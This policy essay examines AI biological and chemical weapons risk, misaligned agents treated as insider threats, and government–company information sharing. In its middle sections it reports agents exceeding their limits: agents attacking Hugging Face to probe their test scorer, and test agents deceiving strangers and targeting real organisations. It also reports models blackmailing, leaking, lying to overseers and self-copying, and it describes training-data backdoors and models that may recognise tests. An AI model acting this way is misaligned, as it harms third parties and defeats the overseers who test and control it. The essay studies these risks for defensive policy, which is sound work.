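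The government chose chemistry as the subject. That was a good choice if Danzig is right, because evaluators should learn more about danger from written answers in a field where trained people can follow recipes. Scale keeps the questions private so that companies can't train their models on them.

With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score of 67% is only about four points either way. DualChem can therefore rank models much more precisely than the laboratory trial could compare its two groups of people. But Scale's research lead said the team also wanted to study how much uplift a novice gets, and a model's score alone can't show this. *SciHazard* (2026), which presents a competing test, argues that existing tests measure factual recall instead of realistic misuse. DualChem's ambiguous questions partly address this criticism, but the model still takes the test without a user.

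Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift* falls between the two designs. Scale worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley to give novices biology problems that they could solve on a computer. Novices with AI consistently beat those with only web search, and beat trained experts on several tests. So AI helped novices a great deal with problems on a computer but had no clear effect on whether they completed laboratory work. The studies used different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But a company that relied only on results from computer-based tests could easily overestimate what a novice can do with its model.

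### Why trials lag behind models

Scale can put its 600 questions to a new model on the day it comes out. Hong and colleagues had to recruit participants and obtain ethical approval before spending eight weeks in the laboratory, and they published almost six months after the last session. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the 43rd day of the trial, when some participants may already have finished the tasks it could have helped with. By November 2026 Anthropic was selling Claude Mythos 5.2, several generations newer than any Claude model in the trial.

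A larger trial would give a more precise answer, but it would take longer to organise, so its results would describe even older models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. An evaluator could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory and volunteers ready, and by repeating only the task on which newer models are most likely to make a difference. Defence experts could help choose that task.

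### How Anthropic reached its judgement

Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, although it found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 has. This need not contradict the laboratory trial, since the models are much newer and the judgement is deliberately cautious. If Anthropic is wrong, it has applied some unnecessary safeguards, whereas wrongly judging a model to be below the threshold could help someone kill thousands of people.

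The safeguards on the public version of the newest model, Fable 5.2, block most biology research tasks and pass them to a weaker model, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 40% from the previous version, and it gives vetted life scientists access to the less restricted Mythos. Experts who know which steps stop real attackers could help Anthropic focus the filter more narrowly on those steps, so that it blocks less ordinary biology.

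Anthropic has decided that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. For Mythos 5.1, it cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. A weapons team needs experienced people largely to guard against the last two problems, by deciding which ideas to drop and noticing when something has gone wrong.

Biological and chemical defence specialists took part in the red teaming behind this decision. Anthropic's description of them could cover serving officials, former officials or contractors. The experts' ratings varied widely. Two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it zero for uplift. The biology experts' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. With so few chemists, the chemistry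 result depends heavily on whom Anthropic invited. People with access to the records of past programmes could help by giving all the experts worked examples of each score.

In a separate exercise run with Frontier Design Group, five biologists with doctorates worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on ways to resist engineered pathogens. The goal was protective, but the work required some of the same skills as designing a weapon.

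The British government had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. UK AISI did test Mythos 5.2 that November, but any findings about biology are not public. Government experts have therefore had less visible influence on these judgements than on the nuclear classifier, for which the NNSA wrote the list of indicators.

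thezvi doubts that Anthropic's method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The automated tests may not help much either. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the newest of those for CB-2 dated from May 2026.

### Does tacit knowledge still protect?

The main argument that making biological weapons takes hands-on experience comes from history. Aum Shinrikyo had money, time and dedicated members, but its biological weapons programme failed. The Soviet Union had written instructions and still had to send people who knew the work. On this view, AI mostly supplies more of what ambitious groups already had. The trial supports this view up to a point, since about 95% of participants with AI failed to complete the core tasks.

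The trial also offers some support for Brent and McKelvey, whose 2025 paper disputes that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. Growing cells is a classic example of a skill that students learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices managed it with only the internet. The researchers had expected it to be much harder. Participants struggled more with molecular cloning, where the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Those were errors of knowledge and analysis, which newer models are likely to make less often. If so, the models' limitations were part of what protected us in 2025.

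Trained scientists pose a different problem because they already have the hands-on skill. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). That wording doesn't establish that they wanted a weapon. But a trial with novices is weak evidence of what such people could do with AI, and CB-1, which is about users with basic training, wasn't written for them. Laboratory automation could further weaken the barrier of hands-on skill by doing some of the work that now requires it.

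Peppin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on AI and biological risk and found much of it speculative or methodologically immature. The need for tacit knowledge is probably still a barrier for a lone novice who wants to make a biological weapon. It is a weaker barrier in chemistry, and hardly a barrier at all for a trained biologist who needs advice outside their own speciality. Nobody knows how long even the barrier for novices will last, because no comparable trial with 2026 models has been published.

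### Who still has the expertise?

In Britain, much of the expertise is at Porton Down, where Dstl's scientists identified the nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018. In the United States, it is spread among the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick and Aberdeen in Maryland, the national laboratories, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security.

Several American offices lost capacity in 2025. The administration proposed dissolving the Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction and dividing its work among other parts of the department. That office had written the government's 2024 report on how AI might help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The White House's pandemic preparedness office had almost no staff left, and Gerald Parker, the senior biosecurity official on the National Security Council, resigned in July. The National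 Institutes of Health also halted work at its high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, citing safety problems. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this capacity the government has since rebuilt, or how many weapons specialists either country could spare for testing AI.

In 2025 Britain promised £1 billion for a biosecurity centre at Weybridge, which mainly studies animal diseases. The centre should help the country cope with an outbreak, but it adds little to what the government knows about how people make weapons.

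Governments are also slowly losing first-hand expertise as people age and die. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969 and Britain gave up its own in the 1950s, so almost nobody now working for either government has made such a weapon. Today's experts rely on defensive research, intelligence, old files and first-hand accounts. Some Soviet scientists who defected or emigrated around the end of the Cold War supplied much first-hand knowledge, but they are now old or dead. Japan executed Endo and Aum's chief chemist in July 2018, so nobody can ask them whether a chatbot would have solved the problems they couldn't.

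## Does expertise about human adversaries help with AI systems that misbehave?

If Aum Shinrikyo's leaders had used a chatbot to help them kill people, that would have been misuse, in which a person directs a model towards harm. Misalignment means that the model pursues something its developers or operators did not intend. Suppose a shop tells an AI agent, a model that can use software and act over many steps by itself, to reduce the number of complaints. It would be misuse if a thief got the agent to send him the customers' addresses, and misalignment if the agent deleted the complaints because that was the quickest way to reduce them.

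A briefing from the House of Lords Library, which does research for Britain's upper house, explains that misalignment can arise when developers give a model objectives that lead it to pursue goals they didn't want. It cites an experiment set in a simulated company, in which models with harmless business goals blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands.

The risk formula needs a different first term here. Nobody plots the attempts, so their number depends on how much people use the model:

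attempts = number of tasks × chance that the model goes seriously wrong on a task

If a model carries out 10 million tasks a day and seriously misbehaves on one in a million, it seriously misbehaves 10 times a day. An intelligence agency may know how many groups want a nerve agent, but it has no informants who could tell it how many tasks a model carries out or how often it misbehaves. Those numbers have to come from the AI company's records and from tests.

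### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which draws on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI, describes a coordinated effort that lasted several days. METR concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked. A summary by the technology company noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

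Agents have also entered an Australian government portal without authorisation. Later in July, UK AISI, a government tester, had an incident during a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the institute's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

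UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' hacking filters, so they had not escaped, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains. But they deceived strangers without specific instructions to do so, and the institute called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 its clearest example yet of this. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

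The 19 actions are a poor measure of how often this happens, because Axios reports they came from "a few connected behaviors". The 10 runs are a better measure, but the rate varied widely around the 8% average between models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs. If UK AISI had divided the 122 runs evenly between models, each would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have gone out of bounds in about half of its runs.

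UK AISI later tested for similar behaviour entirely inside a simulation. GPT-6 Astra, without its hacking classifiers, completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The difference could reflect skill rather than a greater inclination to ignore limits, because Astra, the newer model, is a much better hacker. If both models had tried such an attack in 40% of runs, success rates of 73% and 16% would produce almost exactly these results. To separate inclination from skill, testers would have to report how often each model tried.

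The list of incidents may also be incomplete. According to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI told British MPs in October 2026 that more might come to light.

### The model as a trusted insider

Most security measures are meant to stop people without authorised access, which insiders already have. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should treat AI models in sensitive jobs the way they treat staff with clearances. They start from an official US definition of an insider threat as the danger that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. This definition requires access and harmful action, but not malice.

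Models increasingly have access to sensitive systems. The US Defense Department runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have leaked information, sabotaged work, lied to their overseers and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour in contrived tests won't necessarily recur in real use. Three of the four are from Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour and might gain from the testing they recommend.

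The memo lists human insiders whose cases shaped today's rules. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state and hid it for decades. Ana Montes, a Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, had access to the identities of American covert agents. Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, denied the city control of parts of its network. Childs may be the closest human parallel to a misaligned agent, because he had legitimate control of a system and used it against his employer's wishes without working for a foreign power.

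Agencies have learned to plan for such people. They give staff only the access a task requires, log how they use it, divide sensitive jobs so that nobody can complete one alone, and prepare for someone to betray them anyway. An agency that used an AI agent to write software could do the same. The agent could read only the files for its project. It could propose changes but not install them, and a person would have to approve each one. The agency would keep the activity log where the agent couldn't alter it, and staff would practise cutting off the agent's access.

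Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models under conditions that resemble the actual job, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that still work if both testing and monitoring miss something. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model. Existing programmes may not cover any of this, because most of their rules refer to "a person" or "personnel".

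Some evidence suggests that advice about human insiders improves AI safety work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, a part of MI5, with a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). Both identified sabotage as a central danger. But the safety case did not cover the possibility that an AI might help an outsider get into the company's systems, and it covered the loss of commercial secrets only briefly. Anyone who had investigated human insiders would probably have thought of both, because spies usually report to someone outside the organisation.

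The safety case also assumed from the start that the AI was misaligned, and assessed whether monitoring and controls would detect or contain any resulting misbehaviour. This is the most transferable part of insider-threat work, because a control can work regardless of motive. A locked door stops an employee whether they are angry, in debt or confused, and it would also stop an AI agent whose goals nobody understands.

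### Motives, vetting and punishment

Much of the rest of the work depends on human psychology. Investigators look for debts, grievances, divided loyalties and secrets that would expose someone to blackmail. Models have no debts, and the motive METR reconstructed at OpenAI, which was to learn how a test was scored, would not appear on any list of warning signs for a spy. An experienced investigator who kept looking for a grievance might do worse than a novice.

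Vetting works because people's past behaviour is a rough guide to what they will do, and because a false past is hard to maintain. The nearest equivalent for a model is testing before release. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as a model that behaves correctly when tested and diverges only in use, and argues that no pre-release test can detect one. That claim is true by definition, and it does not show how many models are like this.

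Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations, whether or not it is in a test. Then 300 tests have a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. Testers have an advantage here over vetting officers, who can't put an applicant through 300 different temptations. But if a model can recognise tests and misbehaves only outside them, even 300,000 tests would show nothing. The agents at OpenAI and UK AISI misbehaved during evaluations, so testing can expose some dangerous behaviour, but these cases don't show how much remains hidden.

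Deterrence is the part of this expertise that transfers least well to AI systems. A potential spy may hold back because he fears prison or losing his career. A developer can retrain a model or shut it down, but there is little reason to assume that this prospect influences the model as the threat of punishment influences a person. Revoking access, which the memo also recommends, therefore contains a misaligned model but does not deter it.

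Withdrawing a model is also more disruptive than suspending an employee. When an agency catches one disloyal analyst, the others can carry on working, but every copy of a model probably has the same fault. An agency that took its suspicions seriously would have to withdraw the model from everyone who used it. If it had a million users, officials would be under great pressure to decide that the incident was a one-off.

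### Copies and speed

Using copies of the same model also weakens the division of duties. Suppose each reviewer lets through one harmful change in 100. If two people must approve every change and their failures are independent, one harmful change in 10,000 gets through. If the reviewers are two copies of the same model with a shared blind spot, as many as one in 100 could get through, so the second check adds almost nothing. Using models from different companies should help, though they may have learned similar faults from similar data. A human approver would be better still, if that person reads each change before approving it.

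An investigator often won't have time to read all the evidence. Spending one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the OpenAI incident would take one person about 146 eight-hour days. Human spies often work alone or with a handler, and they risk exposure whenever they try to recruit a colleague, so counterintelligence services have little experience of 700 insiders joining the same attack within days.

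AI systems have to do most of the monitoring. UK AISI's control team designs setups in which AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour for humans to examine. These monitors have the same problem with false alarms as Anthropic's nuclear classifier. The records also need protection. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in the OpenAI case were spoofed.

Investigators of AI incidents have some advantages over investigators of human spies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks they should ask, including whether copies of the agent colluded, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The first two would be familiar to anyone who has investigated a spy ring. The FBI could only ask Hanssen the second question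 and decide whether to believe him, but investigators of an AI incident could in principle answer it by rerunning the model under different conditions.

### When an enemy recruits the model

Intelligence agencies know most about misbehaviour that has a human adversary behind it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe attackers who secretly tamper with a model's training so that it later serves them, like a sleeper agent. In a simple version, called a backdoor, a hidden phrase or situation makes the model misbehave. The most advanced version is a secret loyalty, where the model works for the attacker across many situations without any trigger. They say current models lack the abilities needed for a secret loyalty, but basic backdoors are already feasible. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of very different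 sizes.

Such a case is partly misuse, because a person has directed the harm, and partly misalignment, because the model's legitimate users see only that it doesn't do what they intended. The analogy with human insiders works much better here, since there is again an enemy with aims, a budget and habits. An intelligence agency could say which states are likely to try this, which companies they would target and how they have infiltrated organisations before.

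Banerjee and Aarne propose that teams from the US intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies' systems while private specialists try to corrupt the models. This division of labour is sensible because intelligence agencies routinely break into well-defended companies, but finding a hidden loyalty inside a model is a research problem where they have no obvious advantage.

### What intelligence services have said

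In his annual speech in October 2025, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, raised the possibility of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library quotes him as saying that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and that AI might never "mean" to cause harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to do so. He described this as a future risk that MI5, GCHQ and UK AISI should already be thinking about.

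A year later he treated it as a separate subject. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he distinguished human misuse of AI from "the alignment problem", and called the prospect of an actor that could out-think us "genuinely novel". Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes him saying that he has spent 30 years judging whether threats are credible and urgent, and that he is hard to alarm. That experience gives his concern some weight. But by his own account, there is no historical precedent for such an actor, so he can't draw much from those 30 years about how one would behave.

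McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. It draws on experts from UK AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency to "separate the bluster from the realities". Constantin notes that MI5's two earlier centres cover terrorism and hostile states, where the threats are people. McCallum wants the new centre to give government "a single version of the truth". That would help ministers who hear conflicting accounts from different departments about a terrorist's use of AI. But specialists disagree about when, or even whether, misalignment will become a serious danger, and ministers might learn more from seeing that disagreement than from a single account.

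UK AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI could outpace human control. He was particularly worried that AI systems might improve themselves with nobody involved, writes Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

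### Do security agencies look at too little?

Critics often say that security agencies direct attention to weapons and hacking because they already understand those dangers. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". That same week, it declined to sign the communiqué of an international AI summit in Paris, which had concentrated on inclusivity and sustainability. After McCallum's 2026 speech, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* complained that MI5 had "only scratched the surface" of the danger from algorithms that trap people in echo chambers.

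The usual defence of focusing on weapons and hacking is that these dangers are urgent and testers can measure them now. This is a good defence for hacking, because UK AISI can count how many attacks a model completes but has no equally precise measure of a model's effect on public debate. The defence is weaker for biology. McCallum gives AI-assisted bioweapons the greatest weight of any misuse while acknowledging that the danger is "not yet realised", and nobody has published a laboratory trial of what novices can do with 2026 models. If agencies can prioritise bioweapons based on expert judgement, a lack of measurements is a poor reason to neglect other dangers.

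The change of name also didn't stop UK AISI from working on misalignment. It has one team working on controlling AI systems and another on aligning them with what people intend. Its most striking evidence of misaligned behaviour came from a hacking test, so a narrow programme can reveal a broader problem. But a narrow programme also skews the evidence. Testers have seen agents attack strangers partly because they gave the agents hacking tools and watched for attacks. Those tests wouldn't detect an agent that gave a minister subtly slanted advice.

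The House of Lords Library describes a danger even further from the agencies' experience. People could lose control of AI passively, by trusting automated decisions too much or handing over work faster than they can supervise it, because their competitors are doing so. MI5 would have no suspect to investigate, since nobody is attacking anyone and no system is evading its limits. Detecting the problem early would mean checking how often officials overrule an AI system and whether they still could if it were wrong, which is closer to auditing than to counter-intelligence.

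## How does secrecy limit what companies and agencies can share?

Much of what security agencies know about weapons and hostile states is classified, and much of what they want to learn from AI companies is a trade secret or part of a user's private conversation. Both sides risk losing something by sharing, and some of the laws that govern the exchange were written long before AI models existed.

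### From the state to the company

Suppose the FBI learns that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit engineers at an AI company. The company would like to know which engineers, but their names might reveal the FBI's informant to the foreign service. The FBI may therefore share the names only with someone who has a clearance and a need to know, and few people at AI companies have a clearance.

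A company can get a security clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors it. Officials then look into the company's owners and senior managers and investigate each employee separately. According to Gekker and colleagues, these investigations can cover drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and sometimes include a polygraph test.

Citizenship is a harder obstacle. AI companies recruit all over the world, but US clearances are normally open only to US citizens. In rare cases the government gives a foreign national limited access to classified material, but not to Top Secret documents or Restricted Data. If the person who best understands how a company's model handles physics questions is a foreign national, they may never be allowed to learn why a particular nuclear question matters.

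An engineer with a clearance can read classified material only in an accredited room, and she can't explain what she read to the colleagues who build the safeguards. Suppose she learns that most attackers fail at the third step of making a weapon. She could suggest more tests of that step, but if the step's importance is classified, the suggestion might disclose it.

A safeguard can also reveal the secret it protects. Suppose a government programme found that only one of 1,000 metal alloys works for some purpose, and a company builds a classifier that blocks questions about that alloy. Someone trying to identify it could ask about 500 alloys at once and see whether the classifier blocks the question. Halving the list each time would identify the alloy in 10 questions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the company instead blocked questions about 100 alloys, the person would learn only that the right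 one was among them, but the company would also be refusing to discuss 99 harmless alloys.

Training the model on secret material to teach it what to refuse would be worse. A user might extract the material with a jailbreak, and the government would probably have to treat the model itself as classified.

### Warnings about theft

The most obvious reason AI companies need secret intelligence is to protect their models. An American court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Koreans have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote IT jobs at American companies. Gekker and colleagues cite both cases and point out that ordinary commercial background checks cover little more than criminal records and past employment.

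A company also has to decide how strong a thief to plan for. On RAND's scale of security levels, which Banerjee and Aarne adopt, the third level should stop about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. The fourth should stop about 100 people who work for a year with up to $10 million, and the fifth should stop a state that assigns 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion over several years. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company could reach the third level in about a year and the fourth in two or three, but that the fifth would take at least five years and need the government's help. A company that learns of a billion-dollar operation only after it has begun will not have enough time to build the defence.

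Agencies can share much of what would help companies without revealing secrets. An agency can describe how North Koreans pass job interviews without saying how it found out. It can also test a company's defences without revealing its own tools. According to Banerjee and Aarne, an NSA team in a classified 1997 exercise simulated attacks on American infrastructure and military networks using only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment, and still showed that the defences were inadequate. A similar exercise against an AI company would expose none of the NSA's own methods, though the company wouldn't learn how well its defences would withstand those methods.

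### From the company to the state

A company's most valuable secret is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model. If a company puts a copy on a government network, thieves can try to steal it from there as well, and government networks have been breached before. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people, including security clearance applications.

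If an agency runs a company's model on its own computers, it can see the company's secrets. The company can avoid this by keeping the model on its own servers and letting officials send it questions. But then the company can read the questions, which may be the part the agency most wants to hide.

Companies also have commercial reasons to worry about who learns what an unreleased model can do. NIST notes that CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards, so companies are often giving outsiders the version that would do the most harm if it leaked. Companies that share security information with competitors could be accused of collusion, and a frank report of a near miss could become evidence in a lawsuit.

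User data is even harder to share. US law limits when online services may give the government the contents of private messages, with an exception for emergencies that threaten life. If an agency asked a company to search for particular users, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and require a warrant. Anthropic wrote that the hardest part of its work with the NNSA "wasn't technical" but came from these constraints on both sides.

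### When the model writes the secret

On a literal reading of the Atomic Energy Act, a public chatbot can generate Restricted Data, a problem that hardly arises with other secrets. If a student asks a long series of physics questions and the chatbot works out a correct detail of a warhead, that detail would be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen. It would also be in the company's logs, on servers that the Energy Department never approved, where engineers without clearances could read it.

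The company can't tell that this has happened, because nobody there knows the right answer. It could ask the department, but an official who replied that the passage was classified would confirm that the model was right. The department therefore generally refuses to comment on such material when it appears in public.

Testing raises the same difficulty, because an evaluator who put nuclear questions to the model in an ordinary office would create Restricted Data whenever the model succeeded. A company may therefore have a legal reason not to test its model. The Act's main criminal penalties for disclosure apply to people who intend to harm the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. A company that has never tested its model can more easily deny having such a reason than one that saw the model answer correctly and kept selling it. This is a guess about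 how a court would reason, since the case against *The Progressive* ended before the courts had settled much.

It is also unclear how the Atomic Energy Act applies to the model itself. If a model can produce Restricted Data on request, someone could argue that its weights contain Restricted Data. No agency could enforce that interpretation against an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded.

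The department could remove some of the difficulty with a simple procedure. Companies would send any suspicious transcript through a secure channel and then delete their own copy, and the government would promise not to prosecute companies that did so. If the department required deletion every time, the order to delete would not reveal whether the answer was right.

### The dispute over H5N1

In 2011 a group of scientists and officials tried to create a channel for sharing information that seemed useful but too dangerous to publish. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

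That December, the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods or the exact mutations, because they feared someone could use those details to start a pandemic. They also wanted the government to give the details to people with a legitimate need, such as health officials, who needed the list of mutations to watch for them in wild birds and poultry. The editor of *Science* said his decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for sharing the details this way.

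There was never a working system for sharing the details of Fouchier's H5N1 research only with people who needed them. One reason was that so many people had a good claim to the details. They worked in laboratories and health ministries around the world, especially in countries where H5N1 was killing poultry and people, and nobody had the authority to decide which of them to trust. Refusing them would also have had drawbacks, because Fouchier's virus came from an Indonesian strain, and countries that supply samples for flu research expect to benefit from it.

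The law made limited sharing harder. American export rules generally exempt research that is open to everyone, but the government may require a licence for details that go only to selected foreigners. Publishing the details was therefore legally easier than sharing them with a few hundred trusted scientists. If a US agency had kept an unclassified copy, journalists could have requested it under freedom of information law. Classifying the details would have shut out most of the foreign officials who needed them, and half the work had been done in the Netherlands anyway.

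Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. By then reviewers, colleagues and the audience at a conference in Malta had heard at least some of the results. In March the American advisers looked at revised versions, which made clear that the ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish the main findings of Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June, and Fouchier's was published after the Dutch government granted an export licence.

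An agency sharing a secret with AI companies has an easier job because it has to reach perhaps a dozen firms, most of them American. But the rule that makes it harder to share information with a few foreigners than to publish it could still apply to a company with researchers from 40 countries. The flu dispute also suggests that governments need to set up a channel for sharing before a dangerous result arrives, while nobody is waiting for a decision.

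### Sharing without disclosing

Moving the model into a classified cloud keeps any Restricted Data in its answers where that data may lawfully exist. The NNSA did this with Claude, and CAISI's agreements with companies allow for it. But the engineers who could fix the model mostly can't see what it did wrong, so they have to work from whatever summary the agency can release.

The unclassified indicators that the NNSA wrote for Anthropic are a summary of this kind. Intelligence analysts have long used a similar method called a tearline, in which they put a version of the report without its source below a line on the page so that more people can read it. Without the source, though, readers have trouble judging how reliable the report is. A company that reads "lone attackers usually fail at step three" can't tell whether this comes from forty seized notebooks or one informant's unverified claim.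 Agencies could at least say how confident they are, as they often do in reports for ministers.

If a company has a few cleared employees, they can examine the evidence themselves. Defence contractors have worked this way for decades, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend learning from the Pentagon's programme for sharing information about cyber threats with these contractors. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict access rules can leave a company dependent on a handful of people and put off good recruits. They also suggest that the government could run parts of its background check on AI staff without giving them a clearance. This would help keep spies away from model weights, but it wouldn't allow the staff to read classified documents.

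Software might let each side use the other's secrets without seeing them. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), CAISI signed a research agreement in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for this purpose. OpenMined's PySyft software lets a researcher send a program to wherever the data are kept. The data's owner checks and runs the program, and the researcher gets back only the approved result.

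The owner still has to consider what the results could reveal when combined. Suppose a company lets an agency count the users who asked about a certain poison, but not see who they were. If the agency requests the count for all users and then for all users except one, the difference shows whether that person asked. Testing a secret model with secret questions is more complicated because two owners have something to hide. The questions and the weights would have to be on a computer that neither side could look inside. Hardware that protects data while a program is using it ranked fourth in importance among all the measures that Gekker and colleagues' experts considered. CAISI's agreement is for research, and the uses NIST mentions concern effects on jobs and productivity, so it may be some time before anyone tries this with weapons questions.

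Banks, hospitals and energy companies report attacks to information sharing and analysis centres, which pass on what other members need to know. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set one up for AI. Agencies would share profiles of attackers, unpublished software flaws and live alerts, and companies would share incident reports and details of new attack methods. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan also calls for a centre, but Banerjee and Aarne complain that this centre would serve infrastructure operators that use AI, not the companies that develop it. Those developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, without government involvement or special legal protection.

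Such a centre would struggle to keep its members anonymous. Banerjee and Aarne name five developers that should join. If one of them reported a theft anonymously, each of the others would have only four suspects. The centre would also hold information about all its members' weaknesses in one place, which would make it an attractive target.

### The law on sharing cyber threats

All of this sharing depends partly on whether companies can be sued for it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from legal claims, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. As of early December 2026, the act is in force, but only until 11 December.

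Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since extended it a few months at a time. The Act has lapsed twice, for six weeks from 1 October 2025 and for three days from 31 January 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A temporary funding bill in September extended it through December (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Another funding bill could extend it again. In early December, negotiations were still under way over a bill that would last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*.

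A longer renewal has support from both parties but has stalled in the Senate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee, wants to add a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House put a renewal until 2035 into its annual defence bill. That version would also add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate's own defence bill failed a procedural vote in July for unrelated reasons. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), Democrats won both chambers in November. Paul will therefore lose his chairmanship in January, which removes one obstacle, though the new majority will have many other things to do.

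It isn't clear how much harm the uncertainty has done. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that exchange cyber intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change, although newcomers may have held back. He was more definite about what the government shares with companies, saying that CISA, the cybersecurity agency, now sends out fewer alerts because it has less money and fewer staff. Industry groups are more worried, and say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse where companies and agencies find and fix software flaws together, depends on the Act's protections. But they are lobbying for the Act's renewal, so they have reason to stress the danger.

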